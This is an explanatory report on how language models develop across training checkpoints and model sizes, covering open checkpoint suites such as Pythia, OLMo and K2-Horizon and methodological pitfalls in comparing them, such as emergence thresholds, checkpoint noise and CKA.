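# How language models develop across training checkpoints, and how model size changes that development

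## Checkpoints, model size and the open model suites

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly makes small changes to all of them until the predictions are good. At any point, the developer can save a copy of the parameters, which researchers call a checkpoint. A checkpoint from partway through training is a working but less trained language model, so researchers can measure anything on it that they can measure on the finished model.

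Most developers publish only the last checkpoint or none. A few have published whole series of checkpoints, some for models of several sizes. Outside researchers can use these series to study when in training a model memorises a passage, starts to get a kind of question right or forms some internal structure, and whether a larger model develops in the same way as a smaller one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the models used in much of this work in *Pythia*. They described the subject in terms of training time and scale, and wrote that the effect of scale on finished models was by then well established, but very little work had connected it to what happens during training.

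### From random numbers to an assistant

During pretraining, the long first stage, the network reads sequences from a large body of text and at every position assigns a probability to the token that really comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and xₜ is the token at position t. A lower loss is better. The loss would be 0.69 for a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half, and about 10.8 for a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, as an untrained model roughly does.

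A step is one update of the parameters. The training program computes the loss on a batch of text and finds the gradient, the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower that loss. It then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly. In the Pythia runs, a batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2.1 billion tokens. Batch size varies between developers and sometimes within one model family, so a step number is hard to interpret without it. In OLMo 3, a pair of models from the Allen Institute for AI, 8.4 billion tokens correspond to step 1,000 of the larger model and step 2,000 of the smaller, according to the conversion table in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026).

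How far the parameters move in a step depends on the learning rate, which developers typically raise during the first steps and lower later, following a learning-rate schedule. The Pythia runs lower it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so halfway through it is still at roughly 55 per cent of the peak. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run therefore usually scores somewhat worse than a model whose developers planned to stop at that point and lowered the rate in time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), describes five pretraining runs that held the rate constant to the end. The team then averaged the last few checkpoints instead of lowering the rate.

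The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Pythia uses Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter. These averages are the optimizer states. A researcher needs them, along with the batches that came next, to restart training from a checkpoint and follow the original path, but not to run the checkpoint.

Two stages follow pretraining. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selected mix of text, which often includes instructions and worked reasoning. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, often train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the attempts that score well. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training for 100 billion,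 with a further 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. Developers divide the stages differently, however. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* went through about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training, an eighth as many as in pretraining, including the work on longer texts that the OLMo team counts as a separate stage.

### The same step at two sizes

A step number, once converted, gives the amount of text a model has trained on. The amount of calculation behind it depends on size as well. The usual estimate is

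C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Running one token through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients costs about four more.

At step 1,000, the smallest and largest models in the Pythia suite, Pythia-70M and Pythia-12B, have trained on the same 2,097,152,000 tokens. *Pythia-70M*, the smaller model's card from EleutherAI, the research group behind the suite, lists 18,915,328 parameters for Pythia-70M and 11,327,027,200 for Pythia-12B, excluding embedding parameters.

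Pythia-70M: 6 × 18,915,328 × 2,097,152,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

Pythia-12B: 6 × 11,327,027,200 × 2,097,152,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations

At the same step, on the same text, Pythia-12B has used about 600 times as much computation as Pythia-70M. Pythia-70M's whole run of 143,000 steps takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a total that Pythia-12B passes near step 240. Comparing the two at equal compute would therefore mean comparing the finished small model with a large one that has done less than 0.2 per cent of its training. But the small model trains on far more tokens relative to its size. By the end, Pythia-70M has trained on nearly 16,000 tokens per parameter and Pythia-12B on about 26.

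These figures depend on which parameters are counted. Embedding parameters convert tokens into the vectors that the network works on, and convert its final vectors into scores for tokens. They make up about 73 per cent of Pythia-70M and about 4 per cent of Pythia-12B, so including them reduces the ratio of 600 to 168. Neither count is an exact measure of compute, because the model only looks up entries in the input table but multiplies by the output table for every token. Biderman and colleagues named their models by the total count but recommend using the non-embedding count as the measure of size for most analyses. In their log of hardware use, the smallest model took 510 GPU-hours and the largest 72,300. That ratio, about 140, is smaller still, probably because a very small network cannot keep a GPU fully occupied.

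### Pythia

Before 2023, several groups had released models in a range of sizes, and some had released checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues found that none of these releases met all three of their requirements: public models and data, checkpoints that can be linked to the exact text the model had been trained on by that point, and design choices that stay the same from small models to large ones.

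Meta released OPT in nine sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, but kept the training data closed and made fewer than ten checkpoints public, for only three of the sizes. BLOOM, a multilingual suite of five sizes, offered eight checkpoints. When training became unstable, its developers rewound the run and skipped the offending text, so the sizes differ slightly in what they trained on, and nobody documented how. Researchers often treated the GPT-Neo models as a suite. These had at least 30 checkpoints each, but they differ in code, tokenizer, data and data order. MultiBERTs is a set of repeated runs of one model with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), which shows how much results vary by chance at a single size. Biderman and colleagues considered adding such repeats to Pythia and estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars.

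EleutherAI trained each of Pythia's eight model sizes twice, once on the Pile, an open collection of English text from 22 sources, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. On each dataset, all eight sizes were trained on the same batches in the same order, so a difference between two sizes at a given step cannot come from differences in their training text. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, or 299,892,736,000 tokens, which is just under one pass through the original Pile. The deduplicated copy holds only about 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it begin to repeat data at around step 99,000. Researchers can therefore compare a model shortly before and shortly after repetition begins.

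EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: the random starting state, steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. The closely spaced early checkpoints matter because so much changes at the start of training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the part of Pythia that turns internal vectors into token scores reorganises between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, roughly steps 570 to 1,570. Even Pythia has only one checkpoint in that window, at step 1,000, and the nearest others are at steps 512 and 2,000.

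A tool released with the paper also rebuilds the contents of every batch. Optimizer states are public for at least the 1B model, and EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* includes them for all 154 checkpoints. Researchers can therefore resume training from a checkpoint with different data.

| Model | Non-embedding parameters | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Peak learning rate | Operations by step 1,000 |
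|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.00100 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.00060 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.00030 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.00030 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.00020 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 0.00016 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |
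| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.00012 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 0.00012 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |

The configurations come from Biderman and colleagues, and the last column gives the compute estimate for each. Width is the length of the vector the network uses to represent each token, and attention heads are the units that move information from one position in the text to another.

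The control is good but incomplete. Following common practice, the smallest model trained with a peak learning rate more than eight times that of the largest, so a difference between them at step 1,000 may come partly from the learning rate as well as from size. The numbers of layers and heads do not always increase with size either, and the 1B model has fewer of both than the 410M model. The team also put consistency before performance. For example, it gave the small models far larger batches than was usual for their size, but it reports that this caused no problems and that benchmark scores were close to those of OPT models of equal size.

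Readers of the early literature may encounter a first version of Pythia. Three of its model sizes were trained with batches of 4 million tokens, and the learning rate for the two largest models fell to zero. The model names also left out some of the embedding parameters, so today's 70M was called "19M" and today's 12B was called "13B". EleutherAI retrained all the models and replaced the first version in March 2023. Retraining did not change the findings of the Pythia paper's three case studies, on gender bias, memorised text and the frequency of terms in the data. EleutherAI has since released *PolyPythias*, a set of repeated runs of small Pythia models with other seeds, and has added models smaller than 70M.

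### Later suites

By 2026 researchers had many more checkpoints to choose from. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) ran a single experiment on 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 training histories in ten model families. The models include OLMo, Apertus, K2-Horizon and Hugging Face's small SmolLM3.

The OLMo models have become the main alternative to Pythia. They were trained on far more data, and the suite also covers mid-training and post-training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and *How2Everything* (2026) tested the 32B version at eight points of pretraining, from step 7,000 to step 721,901. The public checkpoints for the 1B model run from step 0 to step 1,907,359, about 4 trillion tokens, and then continue into three branches of mid-training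 (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). The Allen Institute also published a separate set of 37 early checkpoints of the 1B model, one every 1,000 steps up to about 76 billion tokens, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released all intermediate checkpoints and the token mix they actually trained on.

LLM360, an open-model project, at first published single models in depth. Its Amber and Crystal models each have 7 billion parameters, but Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on much more code, so they are useful for studying the effect of data at a fixed size. LLM360's *K2* has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and *K2-V2* followed in December 2025. The Swiss project Apertus released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its successor, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), handles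 images as well as text and comes with its major intermediate checkpoints and all its training data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from each major stage for a model trained on AMD hardware.

K2-Horizon is the newest suite and the most interesting for questions of model size. MBZUAI (2026) launched it on 3 September 2026, describing its models as the world's largest fully open ones. Its 380 checkpoints cover six models and every stage of training. Four of the models share a recipe and a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and these four include two pairs that trained on identical batches. Of the other two, the 0.9B model has a smaller vocabulary and its own schedule, and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens. The 375B model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and its data mix changed during training.

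"Size" is also ambiguous for two of the K2-Horizon models, because they are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The model called 375B-A23B has 375 billion parameters, but only about 23 billion are active for any one token, and the compute estimate uses the active count. By that estimate, its pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. This is half as many as the 4.3 × 10²⁴ for K2-Horizon's ordinary 32B model, which uses all its parameters on every token and was trained on more tokens. Pythia-12B's full training run took 2.0 × 10²² operations, about 1/200 of the 32B model's total.

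In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed point, and token counts refer to pretraining.

| Suite | Sizes | Tokens | Spacing of checkpoints | Earliest after step 0 | Data, data order, optimizer states | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, 70M to 12B | 300 billion | 2.1 billion tokens; denser up to step 512 | 2.1 million tokens | open; one order for all sizes; optimizer states for the 1B | Biderman and colleagues; EleutherAI |
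| Amber, Crystal | 7B each | — | 20 billion tokens or finer | — | a different mix for each | *What do Language Models Learn and When?* |
| K2 | 65B | 1.4 trillion | — | — | open | LLM360 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4 trillion (1B) | 2.1 billion tokens in the early set (1B) | 2.1 billion tokens (1B) | open | *Who Put the I in AI?*; *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | up to 5.9 trillion | about 4 billion tokens (7B) | 4.2 billion tokens (7B) | open, with the exact mix | Ettinger and colleagues; *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) |
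| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15 trillion (8B) | about 210 billion tokens (8B) | 210 billion tokens (8B) | open | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | — | — | — | — | Huang and Cai |
| Instella-MoE | 16B (2.8B active) | — | major stages | — | data mixtures and code | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B, 36B (4B active), 375B (23B active) | 5 to 22 trillion | 36 to 70 checkpoints per model, all stages | — | open; identical batches within two pairs | *K2-Horizon* |

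The newer suites contain stronger models but show less of early training. Apertus's first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, which is 70 per cent of a full Pythia run, and OLMo 3 7B's comes after 4.2 billion. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured when models come to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia, this preference starts to grow before about 100 million tokens, or some 48 steps. For OLMo 3, they could follow only the later part of the curve, because no public checkpoint falls near the start of the curve.

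Pythia still covers the widest range of sizes for controlled comparisons. Its largest model has 600 times the non-embedding parameters of its smallest, and all sizes trained on identical batches throughout. The dense (not mixture-of-experts) models that share K2-Horizon's common recipe range from 3.7 to 32 billion parameters, less than a factor of nine. However, they start about where Pythia's middle sizes end, and they trained on over 70 times as much text. Pythia's wider range largely explains why so much research on checkpoints still uses models from 2023.

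### What is not public

Many well-known models come with downloadable weights and little else. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 releases that offered weights without substantial access to data and code, none disclosed enough for others to replicate the training data, and none gave access to the training code. All 14 open-source releases did both, though Ul Islam and Zaman point out that this is partly true by definition, since they sorted the releases by openness to begin with. None of the 14 met the criterion for stating which languages the corpus contains and in what proportions, and only three did so for subject domains. A new version can also omit information that the previous one disclosed. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17 out of 24, but OLMo 3 lost three points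 that OLMo 2 had, including the one for the compute used in the final training run, and gained three others.

Some releases omit even the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a common point of comparison for open models, has no public base version, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of its pretraining from those of its post-training.

Outsiders know much less about the strongest commercial models. OpenAI, Google and xAI offer theirs as online services, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of releases up to 1 October 2026 that includes GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, warns that the model name a customer selects does not guarantee fixed weights from one day to the next. Outside researchers cannot be sure they are testing the same finished model twice, and they cannot examine checkpoints from earlier in its training. The developers could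 study their own checkpoints, but anyone else's claims about how these models developed are extrapolations from the suites above. K2-Horizon has narrowed the gap in parameter count between the open suites and the commercial models, but it is only weeks old, and most of the published measurements come from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

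## How checkpoints are compared, and what can mislead

To find out whether a larger model learns something earlier, a researcher tests the checkpoints of both models and compares how their scores change over training. The answer depends on easily overlooked choices: what to hold equal between the models, what score counts as having learned the task, and which of several neighbouring checkpoints to test. It also depends on the learning rate when each checkpoint was saved.

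### What to hold equal

In a hypothetical comparison, a small model with 100 million parameters trains on 400 billion tokens, and a large model with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens. Both use batches of 2 million tokens and are evaluated on the same test at the same points.

| Tokens so far | Small: accuracy | Small: loss | Large: accuracy | Large: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 12% | 3.70 | 22% | 3.40 |
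| 10 billion | 22% | 3.40 | 35% | 3.20 |
| 20 billion | 35% | 3.20 | 50% | 3.05 |
| 40 billion | 50% | 3.05 | 62% | 2.90 |
| 100 billion | 60% | 2.93 | 72% | 2.76 |
| 400 billion | 66% | 2.84 | — | — |

Suppose that a model has learned the task once it gets half the questions right. Which one learns it earlier?

| Held equal | Small reaches 50% at | Large reaches 50% at | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
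| Steps | 20,000 | 10,000 | large |
| Tokens | 40 billion | 20 billion | large |
| Compute | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations | small |
| Fraction of the run | 10% | 20% | small |
| Loss | 3.05 | 3.05 | neither |

Steps are the least reliable of these measures, because the number of tokens in a step depends on batch size. If the large model had trained with batches of half a million tokens and learned equally well from each token, it would have reached 50 per cent at step 40,000 and appeared to learn more slowly than the small model.

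Comparing checkpoints by tokens suits questions about exposure to text, such as how soon a model memorises a passage. It works especially well in Pythia, where models of every size have seen exactly the same text at a given token count. Comparing by compute suits a developer with a fixed budget, but it matches small models trained on a lot of text with large models trained on much less.

At the same fraction of their runs, two models with the same shape of learning-rate schedule are at the same point in it, which is the one advantage of this measure. But the fraction also depends on when the developers planned to stop. If the small model's run had ended at 100 billion tokens, its 40-billion-token mark would have come 40 per cent of the way through, and the large model would again have been the earlier of the two.

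Checkpoints can also be matched by loss, regardless of how many tokens each model has trained on. In the invented pair, the two models have the same accuracy whenever they have the same loss, so the large one develops the same way as the small one, but in half the tokens. Loss curves are needed to tell whether real models do this. The comparison requires the same test text and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), because loss per token isn't comparable when one model's tokens are longer.

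*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example. The study trained over 100 models from scratch to examine how the stages of training interact. It gave models with 1 and 4 billion parameters the same mid-training, on mostly mathematical text, and the same fine-tuning, then averaged each model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. At equal pretraining compute, the 1B model (320 billion tokens) scored 14.1 per cent and the 4B model (80 billion tokens) scored 11.3 per cent. With 80 billion tokens each, the 1B model still led, by 12.1 per cent to 11.3. With 160 billion tokens each, the 4B model led by 22.0 per cent to 12.8.

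Comparing the models later in training changed which one did better, whereas matching them by tokens instead of compute changed only the margin. Matching the compute of the 4B model's longer run would require training a 1B model on 640 billion tokens, twice the largest token budget in the study.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Researchers often reduce a curve to a single point in training, the emergence time. This is the first checkpoint at which a model's score reaches a threshold. The threshold can be fixed, such as 50 per cent, or relative, meaning some fraction of the model's own best score.

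In the invented pair, the large model reaches the fixed threshold of 50 per cent at 20 billion tokens and the small model reaches it at 40 billion. If the threshold is instead half of each model's best score, the small model needs 33 per cent (half of 66) and the large model needs 36 per cent (half of 72). Both then pass at the 20-billion-token checkpoint, and the large model's lead disappears. The tie also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, because the large model was only one percentage point short of its target at 10 billion tokens.

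The threshold for counting a task as learned affects how similar the learning order looks across models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* recorded when models from several families learned each of 91 simple tasks, then compared the order for each pair of models using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50 per cent accuracy, and 0.79 with a fixed threshold of 80 per cent held for three checkpoints in a row. With relative thresholds of 50 and 80 per cent of each model's best accuracy, the average fell to 0.53 and 0.50, and some pairs of models had correlations below 0.1. The paper attributes the drop to weak models, which can reach a fraction of their own best score early without being able to do the task. For example, under the 50 per cent relative threshold, a model whose best accuracy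 is 10 per cent counts as having learned the task when it reaches 5 per cent.

I̶t seems likely that the handling of failures also contributes.

When tasks are ranked by how early a model learns them, tasks on which it never reaches a fixed threshold tie for last place, so two models' rankings count as agreeing on the tasks that both models fail. A relative threshold is a fraction of the model's own best score on a task. Any model reaches that fraction, so nearly every task is assigned a checkpoint at which it counts as learned. If scores on a task are near zero, which checkpoint that is may be little more than chance.

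### Scores that jump

The kind of score matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and at successive checkpoints a model gives each correct token the probability in the second column below. Exact match gives credit only if every token is right, so if the model samples its answer, the chance of an exact match is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Checkpoint | Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Exact match, 1-token answer | Exact match, 10-token answer |
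|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.36 | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 0.80 | 0.22 | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 0.90 | 0.11 | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 90.4% |

The probability rises steadily, but the ten-token score stays near zero for three checkpoints and then rises sharply. If a task counts as learned once its score reaches 50 per cent, the model learns the one-token task at checkpoint A and the ten-token task at checkpoint F, although it predicts every token equally well in both. Answer length could therefore explain some of the order in which skills seem to appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* scores all its tasks by exact match, including some that ask for a translated word spelled backwards. The reversed spelling may take more tokens than the word itself.

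Multiple-choice accuracy can jump even more abruptly. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.33 while its probability for the most likely wrong option falls from 0.32 to 0.31, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score z = a log s + b grows smoothly with scale s, but the benchmark reports 1 if z exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The reported score therefore jumps when z crosses τ.

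Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument prominent in 2023. Earlier researchers had described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and his co-authors replied that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025), while linear or continuous metrics produce smooth, predictable change. When they replotted published results with continuous scores, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. Their evidence came from finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of a single model.

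*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that the jumps disappear when the scoring method changes. It says that tasks on the periodic table and French–English translation still show them. It also objects to the statistic used to decide which results count as emergent, which divides the total rise in score by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. For four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10 points, so the statistic is 8.5. This is below the cut-off, although most people would call a move from 20 to 90 a jump.

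Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the argument on checkpoints in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On two multiple-choice exams, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the model's probability for option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0. Both continuous scores, like accuracy, began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong scoring did not create the turning point on those exams. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, since a score can start to improve at a definite point and then improve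 gradually.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with a close continuous equivalent, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. In small models trained to add numbers, results from different seeds still fell into separate clusters under this score, so the exact-match threshold cannot be the only cause of the clusters. This result compares separate runs and does not show whether a single run changes suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks a small model during training and reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

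Some jumps come from the score and some probably do not, so a researcher has to check each one. A continuous score is the better guide to when learning begins. Exact match can still be the right choice for judging when a model becomes useful, because a ten-digit sum with nine correct digits is wrong. But neither score isolates the skill being tested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. If a test supplies such examples, its emergence time may partly reflect when the model learned to use them.

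### A checkpoint is not a finished shorter run

A mid-run checkpoint usually scores below a finished run of the same length because its learning rate is still high. At a high rate, each step tends to overshoot, so the parameters keep bouncing around a good setting. On a cosine schedule like Pythia's, the rate is still about 97 per cent of its peak an eighth of the way through a run and 87 per cent a quarter of the way through.

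To measure the difference, Qi and colleagues compared checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run with separate models trained for exactly 20 and 40 billion tokens on complete schedules. They probably used their 1B model, since its scores match. They tested all four on six benchmarks of language and common sense, then fine-tuned each on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. In the table, the first MATH figure is the percentage of problems the model solved with its single most likely answer. The second is the percentage it solved at least once in 16 sampled attempts.

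| Model | Average on six benchmarks | MATH Level 1 | MATH Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.43 | 2.75 / 17.85 | 3.36 / 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 / 11.44 | 1.90 / 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.38 | 2.97 / 17.96 | 3.36 / 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 / 9.38 | 2.68 / 8.72 |

The checkpoints score lower than the full runs in every column. The gap is only about a third of a point before fine-tuning, but it is large afterward. With 16 attempts, the fine-tuned 40-billion-token checkpoint solves about half as many Level 1 problems as the full run. A researcher looking only at the checkpoints would also conclude that training from 20 to 40 billion tokens made the model worse at these problems when given 16 attempts, whereas the full runs show almost no change.

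The single-answer scores are too low to be strong evidence. Level 1 of the MATH test set has 437 problems, so those four scores correspond to 12, 11, 13 and 6 correct answers. The 16-attempt results are more convincing, though they come from one comparison at one small model size. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of learning rate decay and to data repetition, but their experiment does not separate the two.

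Checkpoint studies of base models may therefore be fairly reliable when the score is an average like the one in the second column, but much less so when researchers fine-tune the checkpoints first. A late improvement may also come from the falling learning rate more than from the text the model was training on at the time. Training a full run for every checkpoint being compared solves this problem but takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use less by resuming from a checkpoint, ideally with the saved optimizer states, and lowering the learning rate over a short extra stretch of training.

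### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next in ways that don't last. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, show how badly this can mislead. They tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model learn from ordinary text afterwards. They trained models with and without the warm-up at three sizes (500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters) on four data mixtures, which gave 12 comparisons. One test was BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

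One study computed the effect of the warm-up twice, once from the last checkpoint alone, at step 10,000, and once as an average over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000. On BLiMP, the two results had opposite signs in 6 of the 12 comparisons. In one comparison at 500 million parameters, the warm-up produced a gain of 2.93 points at the last checkpoint but a loss of 0.28 on the six-checkpoint average, and the warmed-up model was ahead at only two of the six checkpoints. The result also depended on the choice of checkpoint in longer runs. On one data mixture, the difference at 3 billion parameters was +3.0 points after 21 billion tokens, −0.7 after 84 billion and −15.5 after 100 billion.

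An average over ten other benchmarks was much steadier than BLiMP. None of its 12 effects changed sign, and the two estimates differed by 0.54 points on average, against 1.50 for BLiMP. Noise depends on the test, so researchers have to measure it for each one. These comparisons were between training recipes, but the same problem arises when the scores of two model sizes differ by only a few points.

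Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged over checkpoints throughout. Averaging six checkpoints would reduce noise by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six, if the noise at each were independent. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history, so the real reduction is probably smaller. Averaging also makes it harder to tell when a change happened, since six checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart span 5,000 steps. It does not reduce variation between seeds, which requires repeated runs.

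Noise is a particular problem for emergence times, because the first checkpoint above a threshold may be there by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 45 per cent, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. Each checkpoint then has a 16 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of six independent checkpoints passes is about 65 per cent. A model with more closely spaced checkpoints has more chances to pass by luck, so its measured emergence time will tend to be earlier than that of an identical model with fewer checkpoints. Requiring three passes in a row largely fixes this, because the chance that any given three checkpoints all pass by luck is about 0.4 per cent.

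### Comparing the insides of models of different width

Internal measurements are also hard to compare across model sizes. Pythia-70M represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers, and Pythia-12B uses 5,120. The 100th number in one vector has no counterpart in the other, so a researcher cannot subtract one vector from the other or measure the angle between them.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, gets around this by comparing how the two models relate inputs to one another. The researcher runs the same n inputs through both models and records the vectors at a chosen layer of each. These form a table X with n rows and as many columns as the first model is wide, and a table Y for the second model. After subtracting the mean from every column, the researcher computes

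CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes from comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ. Each of these is an n-by-n table showing how similar the model's vectors are for every pair of inputs, so the widths no longer have to match. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

CKA ignores rotation of the vectors and overall changes of scale. This is usually useful, because two models can hold the same information along different directions. But CKA also ignores what later layers do with the vectors, so two models can have a high CKA value and still compute their answers differently.

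The directions with the most variance dominate the result. Imagine two models that share one feature and have 500 unrelated features each. If the shared feature has a standard deviation ten times that of the others, its variance is 100 and theirs is 1, and with plenty of inputs

CKA = 100² / (100² + 500) ≈ 0.95

The two models look almost identical, although they share only one feature in 501. This can happen in practice because language models often have a few very large activations.

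CKA is also too high when there are few inputs relative to the width, and the error grows with model size. Two tables of independent random numbers, one as wide as Pythia-70M and the other as wide as Pythia-12B, have a CKA of about 0.53 with 1,000 inputs, about 0.13 with 10,000, and about 0.02 with 100,000. If both tables are 5,120 columns wide, 1,000 inputs give about 0.84. A researcher could wrongly conclude that large models resemble each other more than small ones do. To avoid this, researchers can use more inputs, use a version of the formula that corrects the bias, or compute a baseline CKA after shuffling the rows of one table.

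A shuffled baseline is also useful for measures other than CKA. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, studied how predictable parameter changes are in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each group of parameters, they measured the share of its next movement that its recent movements could not account for. With a fixed cut-off, whether a group counted as predictable would depend on how they had grouped the parameters. So to follow a layer through training, they set the cut-off at a level that only 5 per cent of comparable shuffled groups would pass by chance.

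CKA gives one number for a whole layer, so it does not identify which features two models share. Crosscoders are designed to find individual shared features, and this report discusses them with the evidence on circuits.

### Finding the moment of change

Researchers can use change-point detection to find whether and where a measure has a transition across checkpoints. The method splits the series of values into stretches. In the simplest version, an algorithm tries every split into two parts, replaces each part with its mean, and adds up the squared errors. It keeps the split with the smallest total if this reduces the error of the unsplit series by more than a penalty chosen to discourage needless splits.

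For the scores 20, 21, 19, 20, 40, 41, 39 and 40, fitting a single mean leaves a total squared error of 804. Fitting a separate mean to each half reduces it to 4, which reflects the clear jump in the middle. But this method can also suggest a jump in a steady climb. For 20, 23, 26, 29, 32, 35, 38 and 41, the same split reduces the error from 378 to 90. A straight line fits that series perfectly, so a fair test has to compare the split with a straight line as well as with a single mean.

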